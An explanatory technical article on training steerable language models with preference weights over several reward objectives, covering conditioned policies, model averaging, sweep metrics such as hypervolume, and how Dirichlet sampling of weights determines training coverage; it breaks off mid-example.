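# How the sampling of preference weights in training shapes steerable language models

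## What does it mean to give a language model preference weights?

Preference weights are numbers that specify how much each of several goals should count in a language model's answers. A company might ask for 80% harmlessness and 20% helpfulness in a product for schoolchildren, ask for the reverse in a tool for toxicologists, and serve both from the same model. Developers supply the weights alongside the prompt during the last stage of training, and score each response by the weights that came with it. The idea comes from multi-objective reinforcement learning, an older field that studies agents with several rewards. Its appeal for language models is that the balance between goals can be chosen when the model is used, whereas ordinary training fixes it in advance.

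### From one reward to several

Ordinary training here means reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. Developers then fit a reward model, a separate network that scores any response, so that the response people preferred tends to score higher. *One Model for All* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard method, which is to choose the reward model $r$ that maximises the average of $\log \sigma(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-))$. Here $x$ is the prompt, $y^+$ the preferred response, $y^-$ the rejected one, and $\sigma$ a function that turns any number into a probability. The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so the scores have no natural zero, and two reward models fitted to different comparisons can have quite different ranges. Developers then train the language model through many rounds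 of trial and error, updating it to make high-scoring responses more likely.

Labellers who give a single score have to combine several judgements. Two labellers can agree that response A is more helpful and response B is safer, yet disagree about which is better because they care about safety to different degrees. In *Panacea*, Zhong, Ma and colleagues (2024) attribute conflicting labels to such differences and recommend collecting data for each objective separately. Helpfulness and harmlessness conflict most clearly on hazardous requests, where a full answer scores well on the first and a refusal scores well on the second.

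With a separate reward model for each objective, $r_1, \dots, r_k$, the balance between objectives can be written as a weight vector $w$, a list of $k$ non-negative numbers that sum to 1. The set of all such lists is the weight simplex, which is a line segment for two objectives and a triangle for three. At a corner, one objective has all the weight. With three or more objectives, points along an edge split the weight between two of them. The scalarised reward of a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the weighted sum $w_1 r_1(x,y) + \dots + w_k r_k(x,y)$.

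A weight of 80% on harmlessness and 20% on helpfulness means that one point of harmlessness counts as much as four points of helpfulness, not that the response should be 80% harmless. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) illustrates the effect of weights with the question "What are some animals i can hunt for fun?" With all the weight on helpfulness, the paper's model listed deer, ducks and other game. With equal weights, it gave a similar list and added advice about local laws and licences. With all the weight on harmlessness, it refused. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the refusal scores 1 for helpfulness and 9 for harmlessness, and that the list with legal advice scores 8 and 5. With 20% of the weight on helpfulness and 80% on harmlessness, the refusal's weighted score is 7.4 and the list's is 5.6. With those weights reversed, the refusal gets 2.6 and the list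 7.4. Training would therefore favour the refusal under the first weights and the list under the second.

The exchange rate that preference weights set between rewards depends on the scale of each reward. If harmlessness scores range over twenty points and helpfulness scores over two, equal weights give harmlessness far more influence on the total. To correct for this, Karouzos and Aletras (2026), in *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters*, standardise each reward across a group of responses to the same prompt before applying the weights. They acknowledge that, as a result, training need not follow any fixed weighted sum of the raw scores. He and colleagues also use the weights as a target. Their method maximises the weighted objective and penalises the model when its average reward vector strays too far from the weight vector.

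Reward models are imperfect, and a language model trained hard against one will tend to find responses that score well without being good. The usual protection is a KL penalty, a cost for moving away from the model's starting behaviour. It equals a strength $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average, over the model's current responses, of the logarithm of how much more probable each response is now than it was at the start. Putting the pieces together gives the quantity that training tries to raise for a given weight vector:

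$$J_w(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,w)}\Big[\sum_i w_i\, r_i(x,y)\Big] - \beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,w)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's trainable parameters, $\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,w)$ for the responses it gives to prompt $x$ under weights $w$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ for the starting model. *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (2026) allows any measure of distance from the starting model in place of the KL term. Zhong and colleagues attach a separate KL penalty to each objective, which is equivalent to using a single penalty because the weights sum to 1.

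The scores a model can achieve depend on how far the objectives conflict. One set of average scores dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of achievable score combinations that no other achievable combination dominates. From any point on it, improving the score on one objective means lowering the score on another. A user who changes the weights is asking the model to move along the front. But linear weights cannot select points where the front bends inward, as de las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues (2026) point out in *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning*. At every weighting, some other point has a higher weighted sum.

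### One training step

A conditioned policy is one language model that receives a weight vector with each prompt and learns to answer accordingly. ("Policy" is the reinforcement-learning word for whatever chooses the actions, here the words of the response.) Wang, Kidambi and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Language Policy*, set out a training loop that later work follows with variations:

1. Draw a prompt $x$ from the training data and a weight vector $w$ from a sampling distribution $p$, often a member of the Dirichlet family, a standard set of distributions over such lists.
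2. Generate a response $y$ from the current model, given both $x$ and $w$.
3. Score $y$ with every reward model.
4. Combine the scores using the same $w$, and subtract the KL penalty.
5. Adjust the parameters so that responses with a high total become more probable under that prompt and those weights.

The weights are both an input to the model and part of how its responses are scored. In *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO*, Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) give the reward models only the original prompt, without the weights. A response therefore gets the same helpfulness score whatever weights the user chose, and the weights only change how that score is combined with the others.

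The fifth step has several versions. Wang and colleagues use the simplest, a policy gradient, which moves the model's parameters in the direction that makes the response more probable, scaled by the combined score. Gupta and colleagues generate two responses, label the one with the higher combined score as preferred, and train on the pair with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that learns from comparisons. DPO uses only the order of the two scores, not the size of the gap between them. Karouzos and Aletras generate eight responses per prompt and reinforce those that score above the others.

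Over many steps, all these versions pursue roughly the same goal:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{w\sim p}\,\big[J_w(\theta)\big]$$

The goal is to find the parameters that give the highest average $J_w$ over weight vectors drawn from $p$. The same parameters are used for the whole simplex. The developer chooses $p$, and nothing in the users' requests determines it.

### Getting the weights into the model

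The most direct way to supply the weights is to write them into the prompt. Lee and colleagues put a sentence such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful" and a short description of each objective before the user's question. Gupta and colleagues use a block that lists each objective's name and its weight to one decimal place, and He and colleagues use special markers followed by numbers. Prompt conditioning adds no parameters and almost no computation when the model runs. But the model has to learn from the rewards how its responses should differ between "0.7" and "0.8", and results can depend on how the developer phrases the weights.

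Parameter conditioning lets the weights change the network itself. Karouzos and Aletras build on low-rank adapters, which are small trainable additions to a large network whose own parameters stay frozen. Each adapter is a product of two thin matrices $B_i A_i$, and there is one adapter per objective. For a requested $w$, each adapted layer uses the matrix

$$W(w) = W_0 + c\sum_i w_i B_i A_i$$

where $W_0$ is the frozen original and $c$ a constant. At 80% harmlessness the network contains 80% of one adapter and 20% of the other. The names can mislead here. Since every response comes from a mixture and every objective contributes to its score, the "harmlessness adapter" also learns from helpfulness scores.

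Wang and colleagues apply the same averaging to full copies of the model's parameters, or to copies of selected layers only, which saves memory. Zhong and colleagues keep a single adapter and reserve a few of its internal scaling factors (the singular values of the added matrix) for the weight vector, multiplied by a learned factor. In all these designs, changing the preference weights always changes the computation, which is not guaranteed when the weights are given as a line of text. The responses may still be much the same if training has not taught the model to distinguish between the mixtures.

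### Specialists and soups

An alternative to a conditioned policy is to train a separate model, called a specialist policy, for each weight vector anyone might want. A specialist is a natural benchmark for a conditioned policy because its parameters only have to serve one weight vector. But training specialists can take many runs. A grid in steps of 0.1 has 11 weight vectors for two objectives, 66 for three and 286 for four. *Rewarded soups* (Rame, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) notes that a fine grid is necessary because small changes in preference can change the best solution considerably.

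Rewarded Soups trains only one specialist per objective, starting each from the same pretrained model. When a user asks for weights $w$, the method averages the specialists' parameters in those proportions, $\theta(w) = \sum_i w_i\theta_i$, and runs the resulting network. It does not train at any intermediate weighting. It is surprising that blending networks works, since a network's output is not a linear function of its parameters. Rame and colleagues rely on the hypothesis, called linear mode connectivity, that the blended model should score at least as high on every reward as the weighted average of the specialists' scores. They argue that a shared starting point makes this plausible, because short fine-tuning runs leave the specialists close together in parameter space. The property fails for networks trained from scratch.

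Rewarded Soups uses nearly the same averaging formula as parameter conditioning, but it trains only at the corners and averages only after training has ended. A conditioned policy instead generates responses from mixtures during training and gets feedback on them.

Wang and colleagues give a small example in which combining specialist models fails. One prompt has three possible responses. The first scores 1 on objective one and 0 on objective two, the second scores 0 and 1, and the third scores 0.75 on both. With no KL penalty, the specialist for objective one always gives the first response and the specialist for objective two always gives the second. At equal weights, the first two responses are each worth 0.5 and the third is worth 0.75, so a good policy should give the third. Mixing the specialists' output probabilities can never produce it, because neither specialist ever does. The paper's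 proof covers mixing outputs, but averaging the specialists' parameters also failed in a test on the same problem. How often real prompts have this structure is an empirical question, but jokes, refusals and hedged answers all seem likely to have compromise forms that neither specialist would produce.

### Scoring a sweep

To evaluate a conditioned policy, researchers freeze it, run the same test prompts at a series of weight vectors, and average each objective's score at each setting. With two objectives, one weight commonly goes from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Wang and colleagues look for two separate qualities in the resulting curve. It should lie far out, which means the scores are good, and it should be well stretched, which means the weights give the user a real choice. The second quality concerns steerability, which is how far and how predictably scores move when the requested weights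 change.

Here is an invented sweep with five settings. The last column is the scalarised return, which is the sum of the two average scores, weighted as the user requested.

| Weight on helpfulness | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Scalarised return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 8 | 7 |
| 0.5 | 7 | 6 | 6.5 |
| 0.75 | 6 | 5 | 5.75 |
| 1 | 9 | 2 | 9 |

Hypervolume is the area (with three objectives, the volume) of all score combinations that lie above a chosen reference point and that at least one setting matches or beats. With (0, 0) as the reference point, the hypervolume here is 56. Between helpfulness 0 and 2, the best available harmlessness is 9, which contributes 2 × 9 = 18. From 2 to 4 it is 8, contributing 16; from 4 to 7 it is 6, contributing 18; and from 7 to 9 it is 2, contributing 4. The setting at 0.75 adds nothing because the one at 0.5 dominates it.

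Span is the difference between an objective's highest and lowest average score over the sweep, here 7 for both objectives. A reversal is a drop in an objective's score from one setting to the next even though its weight has gone up. Helpfulness has one, from 7 to 6, and harmlessness has none. The average scalarised return is the mean of the last column, 7.45. Lee and colleagues call this "inner product", and Karouzos and Aletras call it "alignment" after rescaling the scores. The return at the worst-served weight is the lowest entry in that column, 5.75. A low entry doesn't prove that the model neglects that weight, since a specialist model trained only for that weight might do no better.

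Unlike this responsive model, a flat model gives the same responses at every setting and always scores 7.5 on both objectives. A crossed model produces the five score pairs in the table in reverse order, so a request for pure helpfulness gets the most harmless and least helpful behaviour.

| Measure | Responsive | Flat | Crossed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypervolume from (0, 0) | 56 | 56.25 | 56 |
| Span, helpfulness / harmlessness | 7 / 7 | 0 / 0 | 7 / 7 |
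| Reversals, helpfulness / harmlessness | 1 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 3 / 4 |
| Average scalarised return | 7.45 | 7.5 | 4.15 |
| Return at the worst-served weight | 5.75 | 7.5 | 2 |

The flat model ignores its weights, yet it has the best figure in every row except span. A user with middling priorities would be better off with it, but a user who wants only helpfulness, or only harmlessness, gets 7.5 where the responsive model offers 9, and no setting will change that. By contrast, the crossed model's fault shows up in the scalarised returns but not in hypervolume or span, because neither depends on which weights produced which scores. A related measure called expected utility also misses the fault, because it credits each weighting with the best point anywhere in the sweep. It gives the responsive and crossed models the same 7.8, and de las Heras Molins and colleagues object to it for this reason.

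Hypervolume also depends on the reference point. With a reference point of (−5, −5), the responsive model scores 171 and the flat one 156.25, but with (2, 2), the responsive model scores 24 and the flat one 30.25. A distant reference point makes extreme settings count for more. Lee and colleagues place theirs just below the worst scores of any method in the comparison, so adding one poor method can change the ranking of the others. Karouzos and Aletras set theirs at zero after rescaling the scores. Hypervolumes from different papers are therefore not comparable, and even within one paper, a small difference means little unless the curve is also shown.

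Flat models also occur in real experiments. Karouzos and Aletras trained a control model with the weights fixed at 50/50, then tested it across a range of weights. Its hypervolume was 0.82, against 0.87 for their full method, but its span in helpfulness was only 0.12, against 1.93. de las Heras Molins and colleagues found that game-playing agents with no weight input had the highest hypervolume in two games out of three. They recommend adding a rank correlation for each objective, which measures whether scores on that objective rise as its weight increases. For helpfulness, the correlation is 0.9 in the responsive model and −0.9 in the crossed one. It is undefined for the flat model, because identical scores can't be ranked.

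## Which weights does a training run actually sample?

A test sweep counts every weight setting equally, including the corners of the weight simplex, but training seldom samples them equally. Coverage, the amount of training each region of the simplex receives, depends on the sampling distribution and the number of draws. Papers tend to report both briefly, sometimes only in an appendix, but readers can use them to calculate coverage. With more than three objectives, the result is far from what the word "uniform" suggests.

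### The Dirichlet distribution

A Dirichlet distribution has one positive number per objective, the concentration $\alpha_i$. With $k$ objectives, its density at a weight vector $w$ is

$$p(w)=\frac{\Gamma(\alpha_1+\dots+\alpha_k)}{\Gamma(\alpha_1)\cdots\Gamma(\alpha_k)}\;w_1^{\alpha_1-1}\cdots w_k^{\alpha_k-1}$$

Here $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. The first factor only scales the density so that the total probability is 1, and the powers of the weights determine its shape. If every concentration is 1, the exponents are all zero and sampling is uniform. Below 1, the exponents are negative, so the density rises without limit as any weight approaches zero, which favours corners and edges. Above 1, the density falls to zero at the edges and peaks in the middle.

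With three objectives and all concentrations at 0.5, the density is proportional to $1/\sqrt{w_1w_2w_3}$. It is lowest at the centre of the triangle, high along the edges and highest near the corners, where two weights are close to zero. Any given weight falls below 0.05 in 22% of draws, compared with 10% under uniform sampling. With all concentrations at 5, the density is proportional to $(w_1w_2w_3)^4$, and the chance that some weight reaches 0.9 is about one in five million.

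To draw a weight vector, a program generates one positive random number per objective from a gamma distribution with shape $\alpha_i$, then divides each number by their total. When the concentrations $\alpha_i$ are small, most of these numbers are tiny and an occasional one is much larger, so one objective often gets nearly all the weight. Replacing the gamma draws with ordinary random numbers between 0 and 1 doesn't sample weight vectors uniformly, because it too rarely gives one objective most of the weight. With two objectives, one weight reaches 0.9 in only 11% of such draws, against 20% under a uniform distribution over weight vectors. With three objectives, the figures are 0.6% and 3%.

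The concentrations need not be equal. *COS-DPO* (Ren, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) trains one conditioned model on existing comparisons for several objectives, and it gives an objective's average weight as its concentration divided by the sum of all the concentrations. One of its tests uses concentrations of 0.5 and 0.2, so the first objective's average weight is 0.71. The paper also gives the variance. For two objectives with the same concentration $\alpha$, the variance is $1/(4(2\alpha+1))$, so a weight has a standard deviation of 0.29 at $\alpha=1$, 0.40 at $\alpha=0.3$ and 0.15 at $\alpha=5$. Wang and colleagues describe a concentration of 0.3 as "more narrow" than uniform, presumably because the draws crowd into small regions near the corners. The term can mislead, because the weights vary more than they do under uniform sampling.

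The next table gives the consequences for two objectives.

| Concentration | Draws with one weight at least 0.9 | Expected number in 30,000 draws | Draws with both weights between 0.4 and 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 57% | 17,000 | 9% |
| 0.5 | 41% | 12,300 | 13% |
| 0.7 | 30% | 9,100 | 16% |
| 1 | 20% | 6,000 | 20% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 53 | 47% |

### Near the corners

Uniform sampling covers the corners reasonably well when there are two objectives. It stops doing so very quickly as objectives are added. The chance that some weight is at least 0.9 is

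$$k\times 0.1^{\,k-1}$$

The weight vectors with $w_1\ge 0.9$ form a copy of the whole simplex with edges a tenth as long. The simplex has $k-1$ dimensions, so the copy has $0.1^{k-1}$ of its volume. Each of the $k$ corners has one such copy, and the copies don't overlap, because two weights cannot both be at least 0.9.

Wang and colleagues trained their main multi-reward models for 30,000 steps and drew one weight vector per step, so 30,000 is a realistic number of draws.

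| Objectives | Chance that some weight is at least 0.9 | Expected number in 30,000 uniform draws | Average size of the largest weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 6,000 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 3% | 900 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 0.05% | 15 | 0.46 |
| 10 | 1 in 100 million | 0.0003 | 0.29 |

With five objectives, fifteen draws average three per corner, and there is about a 5% chance that a given corner gets none. With ten objectives, a developer would have to repeat the run more than 3,000 times to expect a single draw near any corner. As the last column shows, a typical uniform draw over ten objectives gives the most heavily weighted objective less than a third of the weight, so training includes almost no weightings close to a request such as "mostly harmlessness".

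Uniform sampling draws weights near an edge, where two objectives hold almost all the weight, somewhat more often than weights near a corner, where one does, but still too rarely. With five objectives, a given pair holds at least 0.9 of the weight in 0.37% of uniform draws, or about 111 times in 30,000. With ten objectives, the chance is about 8 in 100 million.

Lowering the concentration has a much larger effect when there are many objectives. With two objectives, lowering it from 1 to 0.5 roughly doubles the share of draws near a corner. With five, the expected number of near-corner draws rises from 15 to about 580. With ten, it rises from practically zero to only two or three.

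The number of draws also depends on whether the program draws weights once per batch or once per prompt. Wang and colleagues use the same weight vector for a whole batch of 32 prompts, because their method has to mix the network's parameters each time the weights change. Gupta and colleagues put the weights in the prompt, where changing them takes no extra computation, and draw separately for every prompt. Separate draws would increase the number of weight vectors from 30,000 to 960,000. In the five-objective case, the expected number of near-corner responses is 480 either way. With one draw per batch, they are concentrated in about 15 batches. With one draw per prompt, they are spread across the run, so it is unlikely that any corner will be missed by chance.

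Test weights can be distributed very differently from training weights. Zhong and colleagues tested a ten-objective model at 715 weight vectors, spaced 0.25 apart. Ten of these are corners and another 135 lie on edges, so a fifth of the test was at points that uniform sampling would almost never reach. In training, however, they combined uniform sampling with extra draws at the corners, though they don't say how many. If even 1% of 30,000 draws went to the corners, each corner would get about 30.

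### Exact corners and edges

A draw near a corner is still not a draw at the corner. A continuous distribution assigns probability to a region by adding up the density over its length, area or volume. A single point has no length, and the edge of a triangle has length but no area. So the probability of drawing a weight of exactly 1 is zero, and so is the probability that one of three weights is exactly 0. This is true for every concentration, including those below 1, where the density itself has no upper limit. (Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so very small concentrations can produce an occasional exact corner by accident.)

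The same fact limits what can be proved. Zhong and colleagues show that if a model is flexible enough to suit every weight vector and is trained to the best possible average over the simplex, it recovers the Pareto front for almost every preference. "Almost every" means that the result may fail on any set of weight vectors with zero probability. Under a continuous distribution, the corners and edges together have zero probability, so a model could behave badly at all of them without lowering the average that training maximises. Giving the corners some probability of their own, as the paper's experiments do, extends the guarantee to the corners but not to the edges.

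How much the gap matters depends partly on how the weights enter the model. If the network mixes its parameters in proportion to the weights, 0.999 and 1 produce nearly identical networks, but if the model receives the weights as text, the strings "1.0" and "0.0" may never have appeared in training.

### Rounding the weights

Rounding removes the problem of zero probability. Gupta and colleagues reduce each weight to one decimal place, which replaces the continuous simplex with a finite grid. The number of grid points is the number of ways to share ten tenths among $k$ objectives:

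$$\binom{10+k-1}{k-1}$$

As before, this gives 11 settings for two objectives and 66 for three. It gives 1,001 for five and 92,378 for ten, which is about three times the number of draws in a 30,000-step run.

A grid makes it possible to sample a corner exactly, but ordinary rounding doesn't sample all the settings equally. With two objectives and uniform draws, any first weight from 0.05 to 0.15 rounds to 0.1, and every other setting up to 0.9 also covers an interval of width 0.1. The end settings cover only half that width, because weights can't fall below 0 or rise above 1. Each of the nine inner settings therefore gets 10% of the draws, and each end setting gets 5%. In 30,000 draws, that is about 3,000 for "0.1" and 1,500 for "0.0".

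With three objectives, the shortfall in draws at the corners is larger. If the program moves each uniform draw to the nearest of the 66 grid points, an inner setting gets an average of 600 of 30,000 draws, an edge setting half as many (300) and a corner a sixth as many (100). Rounding each weight separately can also produce weights that don't sum to 1. For example, 0.26, 0.27 and 0.47 become 0.3, 0.3 and 0.5, which add up to 1.1. The program needs a rule for correcting these cases, and the rule affects how often each setting comes up.

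A lower concentration can offset the loss. Gupta and colleagues used a concentration of 1 for their helpfulness and harmlessness task and 0.7 for summarisation, because those values gave the best results. Assuming ordinary rounding, 0.7 happens to cover the eleven settings almost evenly. The two ends get 9.3% each, their neighbours get 11% each and the middle setting gets 8%, compared with 9.1% for exactly equal shares. Although 1 and 0.7 look similar, the summarisation task sampled the end settings almost twice as often as the helpfulness and harmlessness task did.

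A developer can also draw grid points directly, with equal probability, instead of sampling from a continuous distribution. Out of 30,000 draws, about 150 then land exactly on a corner with five objectives, and about three with ten. The choice between a regular grid and random draws is an old one in optimisation, where people solve a problem with several criteria as a series of weighted sums. *Insights into Weighted Sum Sampling Approaches for Multi-Criteria Decision Making Problems* (Williams and Cai, 2024) compares systematic and random ways to generate the weights, considering computing cost and weight vectors that lead to the same solution. In that setting, each weight vector starts a separate calculation, so a redundant one wastes time but doesn't affect the solutions found with the others. In a conditioned policy, by contrast, every draw changes the same set of parameters.

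### What published methods draw

Most of the methods here sample weights from the simplex, but from different parts of it. The extremes are Rewarded Soups, which trains only at the corners, and Karouzos and Aletras's 50/50 control model, which was trained only at the midpoint.

*Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) represents a preference as a direction instead of a point on the simplex. A direction is a list of numbers, possibly negative, whose squares sum to 1. One of the paper's examples is a request for a response that maximises 0.8 times helpfulness minus 0.6 times verbosity, which no weight vector on the simplex can express because its weights cannot be negative. The method, called directional preference alignment, samples a prompt and a direction together, generates several responses, keeps the one with the highest combined score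 and fine-tunes the model on it. The paper treats the distribution over directions as a model of the target users, so in principle training should cover the requests those users are likely to make.

A direction whose components are all positive can be converted to an equivalent weight vector by dividing each component by their sum. For example, (0.8, 0.6) becomes weights of about 0.57 and 0.43, which rank responses in the same order. Sampling directions uniformly doesn't sample weights uniformly, so two papers could both report "uniform" sampling but use different distributions of weights. If a developer drew angles uniformly between the two pure objectives, one of the equivalent weights would be at least 0.9 in 14% of draws, compared with 20% for uniform weights.

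| Source | What training draws | When it draws |
|---|---|---|
| Rame and colleagues | Corners only, with a separate model for each | Fixed for each specialist |
| Wang and colleagues | Dirichlet with concentration 1 in the main experiments, and 0.3 and 0.5 in others | Once per batch |
| Gupta and colleagues | Dirichlet with concentration 1 or 0.7, reduced to one decimal place | Once per prompt |
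| Zhong and colleagues | Random points on the simplex, with extra probability on the corners | Once per batch |
| Ren and colleagues | Dirichlet, with concentrations from 0.2 to 1.1 in sensitivity tests | Once per training step |
| Wang, Lin and colleagues | Directions, which may include negative numbers | With each sampled prompt |

Some methods also sample the strength of the KL penalty, so that users can later choose how far the model should move from its starting behaviour. In one set of experiments, Wang and colleagues varied the penalty's share of the total objective from 0.01 to 1. They drew half the values from below 0.02, reasoning that a large share mostly keeps the model near its starting behaviour and teaches it little. Ren and colleagues experimented with a separate strength for each objective, drawn uniformly between 0.67 and 1.5, on a search-ranking task. Each extra quantity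 adds a dimension to the space that the same number of samples has to cover.

### When the data determine the coverage

Other steerable models take target scores as input instead of weights, so they have no distribution of weights to sample from. A user might ask for helpfulness 9 and harmlessness 7. Rewards-in-Context, which Gupta and colleagues use as a comparison, is one such model. It puts reward values in the prompt and trains by supervised fine-tuning (imitating example responses), followed by rounds in which the model generates responses and reward models select among them.

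SteerLM, an earlier method that Wang, Lin and colleagues discuss, is a simpler example of the principle. The model learns to produce each response in a dataset given the prompt and the scores that the response received. These scores come with the dataset rather than from a chosen distribution, so each combination of scores appears in training as often as it does in the dataset.

Suppose a dataset has 10,000 responses, of which 6,000 are very helpful but unsafe, 3,900 are safe but unhelpful, and 100 are both helpful and safe. The model then learns to handle requests for high scores on both from only 1% of the examples, regardless of how many users want both. There is no Dirichlet concentration to adjust, so the developer has to collect or generate more responses that are both helpful and safe, or repeat the existing ones more often.

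Some combinations of scores may be missing because no response could achieve them. Wang, Lin and colleagues give the example of summarising *Romeo and Juliet* with helpfulness 10 and verbosity 1. A summary that short may not be able to earn the top helpfulness score, and they warn that the model may respond to such a target in an uncontrolled way. Weights don't have this problem, since every weight vector has some best achievable response, even if training never sampled it.

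## Why does the sampling distribution matter if the model can read the weights?

In principle, uneven coverage doesn't have to do harm. A conditioned policy receives the weights with every prompt, so it can refuse a hazardous request at 80% harmlessness and answer it at 20%, and learning one response doesn't have to make the other worse. If one set of parameters gave the best possible responses at every weight vector, the sampling distribution might affect how quickly training found those parameters, but not which parameters were best.

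### The same optimum under every distribution

Let $V^*(w)$ be the highest value of $J_w$ that the model could reach if it only had to serve the weight vector $w$. No parameters can beat $V^*(w)$ anywhere on the simplex, so none can beat its average under any sampling distribution $p$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{w\sim p}[J_w(\theta)] \le \mathbb{E}_{w\sim p}[V^*(w)]$$

Suppose that a single set of parameters $\theta^*$ reaches $V^*(w)$ at every weight vector. The two sides are then equal for $\theta^*$, whatever $p$ is. So a developer who samples mostly corners and one who samples mostly the centre have the same best solution.

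To rule out worse solutions, $p$ also needs full support, meaning it gives some probability to every open region of the simplex, however small the region. Otherwise, a model can do badly in a region that $p$ never samples without lowering its average. This requirement is weak, since every Dirichlet distribution meets it, even one that almost never samples near the corners.

Zhong and colleagues rely on this argument for Theorem 4.1 of the Panacea paper, which guarantees the Pareto front for "almost every preference". The theorem has two premises.

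One premise, about representation, is that the conditioned policy can maximize the weighted objective for any weight vector. The proof requires the same parameters to do this for every weight vector. Lee and colleagues read the premise this way and call the condition simultaneous realizability. The wording also allows a weaker reading, in which each weight vector can have its own parameters, but a collection of specialists would satisfy that.

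The other premise is that, at a fixed weight vector, the model can represent any probability distribution over responses. The proof uses this to show that the front can't bend inward, so linear weights can reach all of it. If the model can represent two policies, it can also represent a blend that follows one 30% of the time and the other 70%. The blend's average rewards lie on the straight line between those of the two policies, and its KL penalty is no larger than the same weighted average of their penalties. Lee and colleagues call the premise an idealisation for any single parameterisation.

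Under a continuous distribution, "almost every" leaves out the exact corners and edges. *ParetoSlider* (2026), which applies preference weights to image and video generators, therefore forces some draws onto them. In theory, the gap would also close if a model's scores changed continuously with the weights, because the model couldn't then be optimal all the way up to a corner and poor at the corner itself. Models that mix their parameters should have this continuity, but models that read the weights as text may not.

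The representation premise is the one that fails in practice. Wang and colleagues point out that an exact solution may need a set of policies that grows exponentially with the number of objectives, and they assume that one language model can approximate that set. A limited training budget has much the same effect as a limited model, because training may stop before it finds suitable parameters, even if they exist. Zhong and colleagues plotted the front at successive training steps and found that the model learned harmlessness first, then helpfulness, and only then covered a broad front.

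Lee and colleagues therefore relax the premise. They assume that some parameters come within $\varepsilon$ of $V^*(w)$ at every weight vector, and they suggest comparing the model with specialists to get a sense of how large $\varepsilon$ must be. A model with the best possible average would then fall short of $V^*$ by at most $\varepsilon$ on average over $p$, but all of that shortfall could be concentrated in a region with little probability. If the region has 3% of the probability, its average shortfall could be as large as $\varepsilon/0.03$, which is about 0.33 even when $\varepsilon$ is only 0.01.

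### How an average can sacrifice a corner

Lee and colleagues prove a lemma about the trade that this makes possible. They divide the simplex into a common region and a rare one, and compare two policies. One of them earns $\Delta$ more than the other throughout the common region and $\Delta$ less throughout the rare region. If the rare region has probability $q$, the difference between their averages is

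$$(1-q)\Delta - q\Delta = (1-2q)\Delta$$

This is positive whenever $q$ is below one half. Training on the average therefore favors the policy that neglects the rare region, even though that policy's worst score is lower.

With three objectives and uniform sampling, 3% of draws give one objective a weight of at least 0.9. These draws fall in the three corners of the weight space, which together can serve as the rare region. Let $\Delta$ be 0.2. The scores below are invented, but the differences between the rows depend only on the 3% and $\Delta$.

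| Policy | Away from the corners (97%) | Near the corners (3%) | Average | Worst weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.794 | 0.6 |
| Neglects corners | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.982 | 0.4 |

Neglecting the corners raises the average by 0.188 and lowers the score at the worst weight by 0.2.

When 3% of draws fall near the corners of the simplex, an improvement of just over 0.006 elsewhere offsets a loss of 0.2 there. If the developer raised that share to 20%, offsetting the same loss would take an improvement of 0.05. So when one model can't serve everyone equally well, the sampling distribution determines how large a gain for some users offsets a loss for users with different priorities, whether or not the developer thought of it that way.

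The lemma assumes that the model has to choose between these two policies. If a third policy could score 1.0 away from the corners and 0.6 near them, training would favour it over both. How often language models face such a forced choice is an empirical question. The same problem can arise in any region of weights that is rare in training and can only be served well by scoring lower elsewhere. This is why Lee and colleagues move the sampling distribution towards badly served weights during training.

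### A model that barely uses its weights

A second possible explanation is that the model has enough capacity to behave differently at different weights but hasn't learned to tell the weights apart.

In the extreme case, a policy ignores $w$. Its average rewards are then the same at every setting, so its weighted reward averaged over $p$ equals those rewards weighted by $\mu$, the mean weight vector. Such a policy does best by becoming a specialist for $\mu$. Zhong and colleagues derive the same result for ordinary RLHF with several labellers, who correspond to the draws from $p$. If each labeller has a personal weight vector and labels a share of the data, training on the pooled labels optimises for the average of those vectors. Two labellers with weights of 90/10 and 10/90 and equal shares would get a 50/50 model, which neither of them wanted.

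When a Dirichlet distribution's concentrations are all equal, its mean is the same whatever their value. The best policy that ignores the weights is therefore the same at a concentration of 0.3 as at 5. The concentration can only affect the model through the part of training that teaches it to use the weights.

The training gradient can be split to isolate that part. Leave the KL penalty aside, and let $g_i(w)$ be the gradient of the average reward on objective $i$ when the model runs at weights $w$. It is the direction in which to move the parameters to raise that reward. Training follows the average of $w_i\,g_i(w)$, summed over objectives. Writing $w_i$ as its mean $\mu_i$ plus a deviation $w_i-\mu_i$ gives

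$$\mathbb{E}_p[w_i\,g_i(w)] = \mu_i\,\mathbb{E}_p[g_i(w)] + \mathbb{E}_p[(w_i-\mu_i)\,g_i(w)]$$

The last term is the covariance between $w_i$ and $g_i(w)$, because the deviation averages to zero. Lee and colleagues use this decomposition to identify the limits of their result on KL strength.

The shared part, which is multiplied by $\mu_i$, trains the model to do whatever improves objective $i$ on average across all settings, such as writing relevant and coherent answers. The covariance part trains the model to behave differently when objective $i$ has more weight. It is zero for any parameter whose effect on the rewards is the same at every setting.

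A toy example shows the effect of the concentration. Suppose a prompt has two possible responses. A full answer scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness, and a refusal scores the reverse. The model gives the full answer with probability $\sigma(a+b(w-\tfrac12))$, where $w$ is the weight on helpfulness. The parameter $a$ controls how likely the model is to answer in general, and $b$ controls how strongly that probability depends on $w$. Both start at zero.

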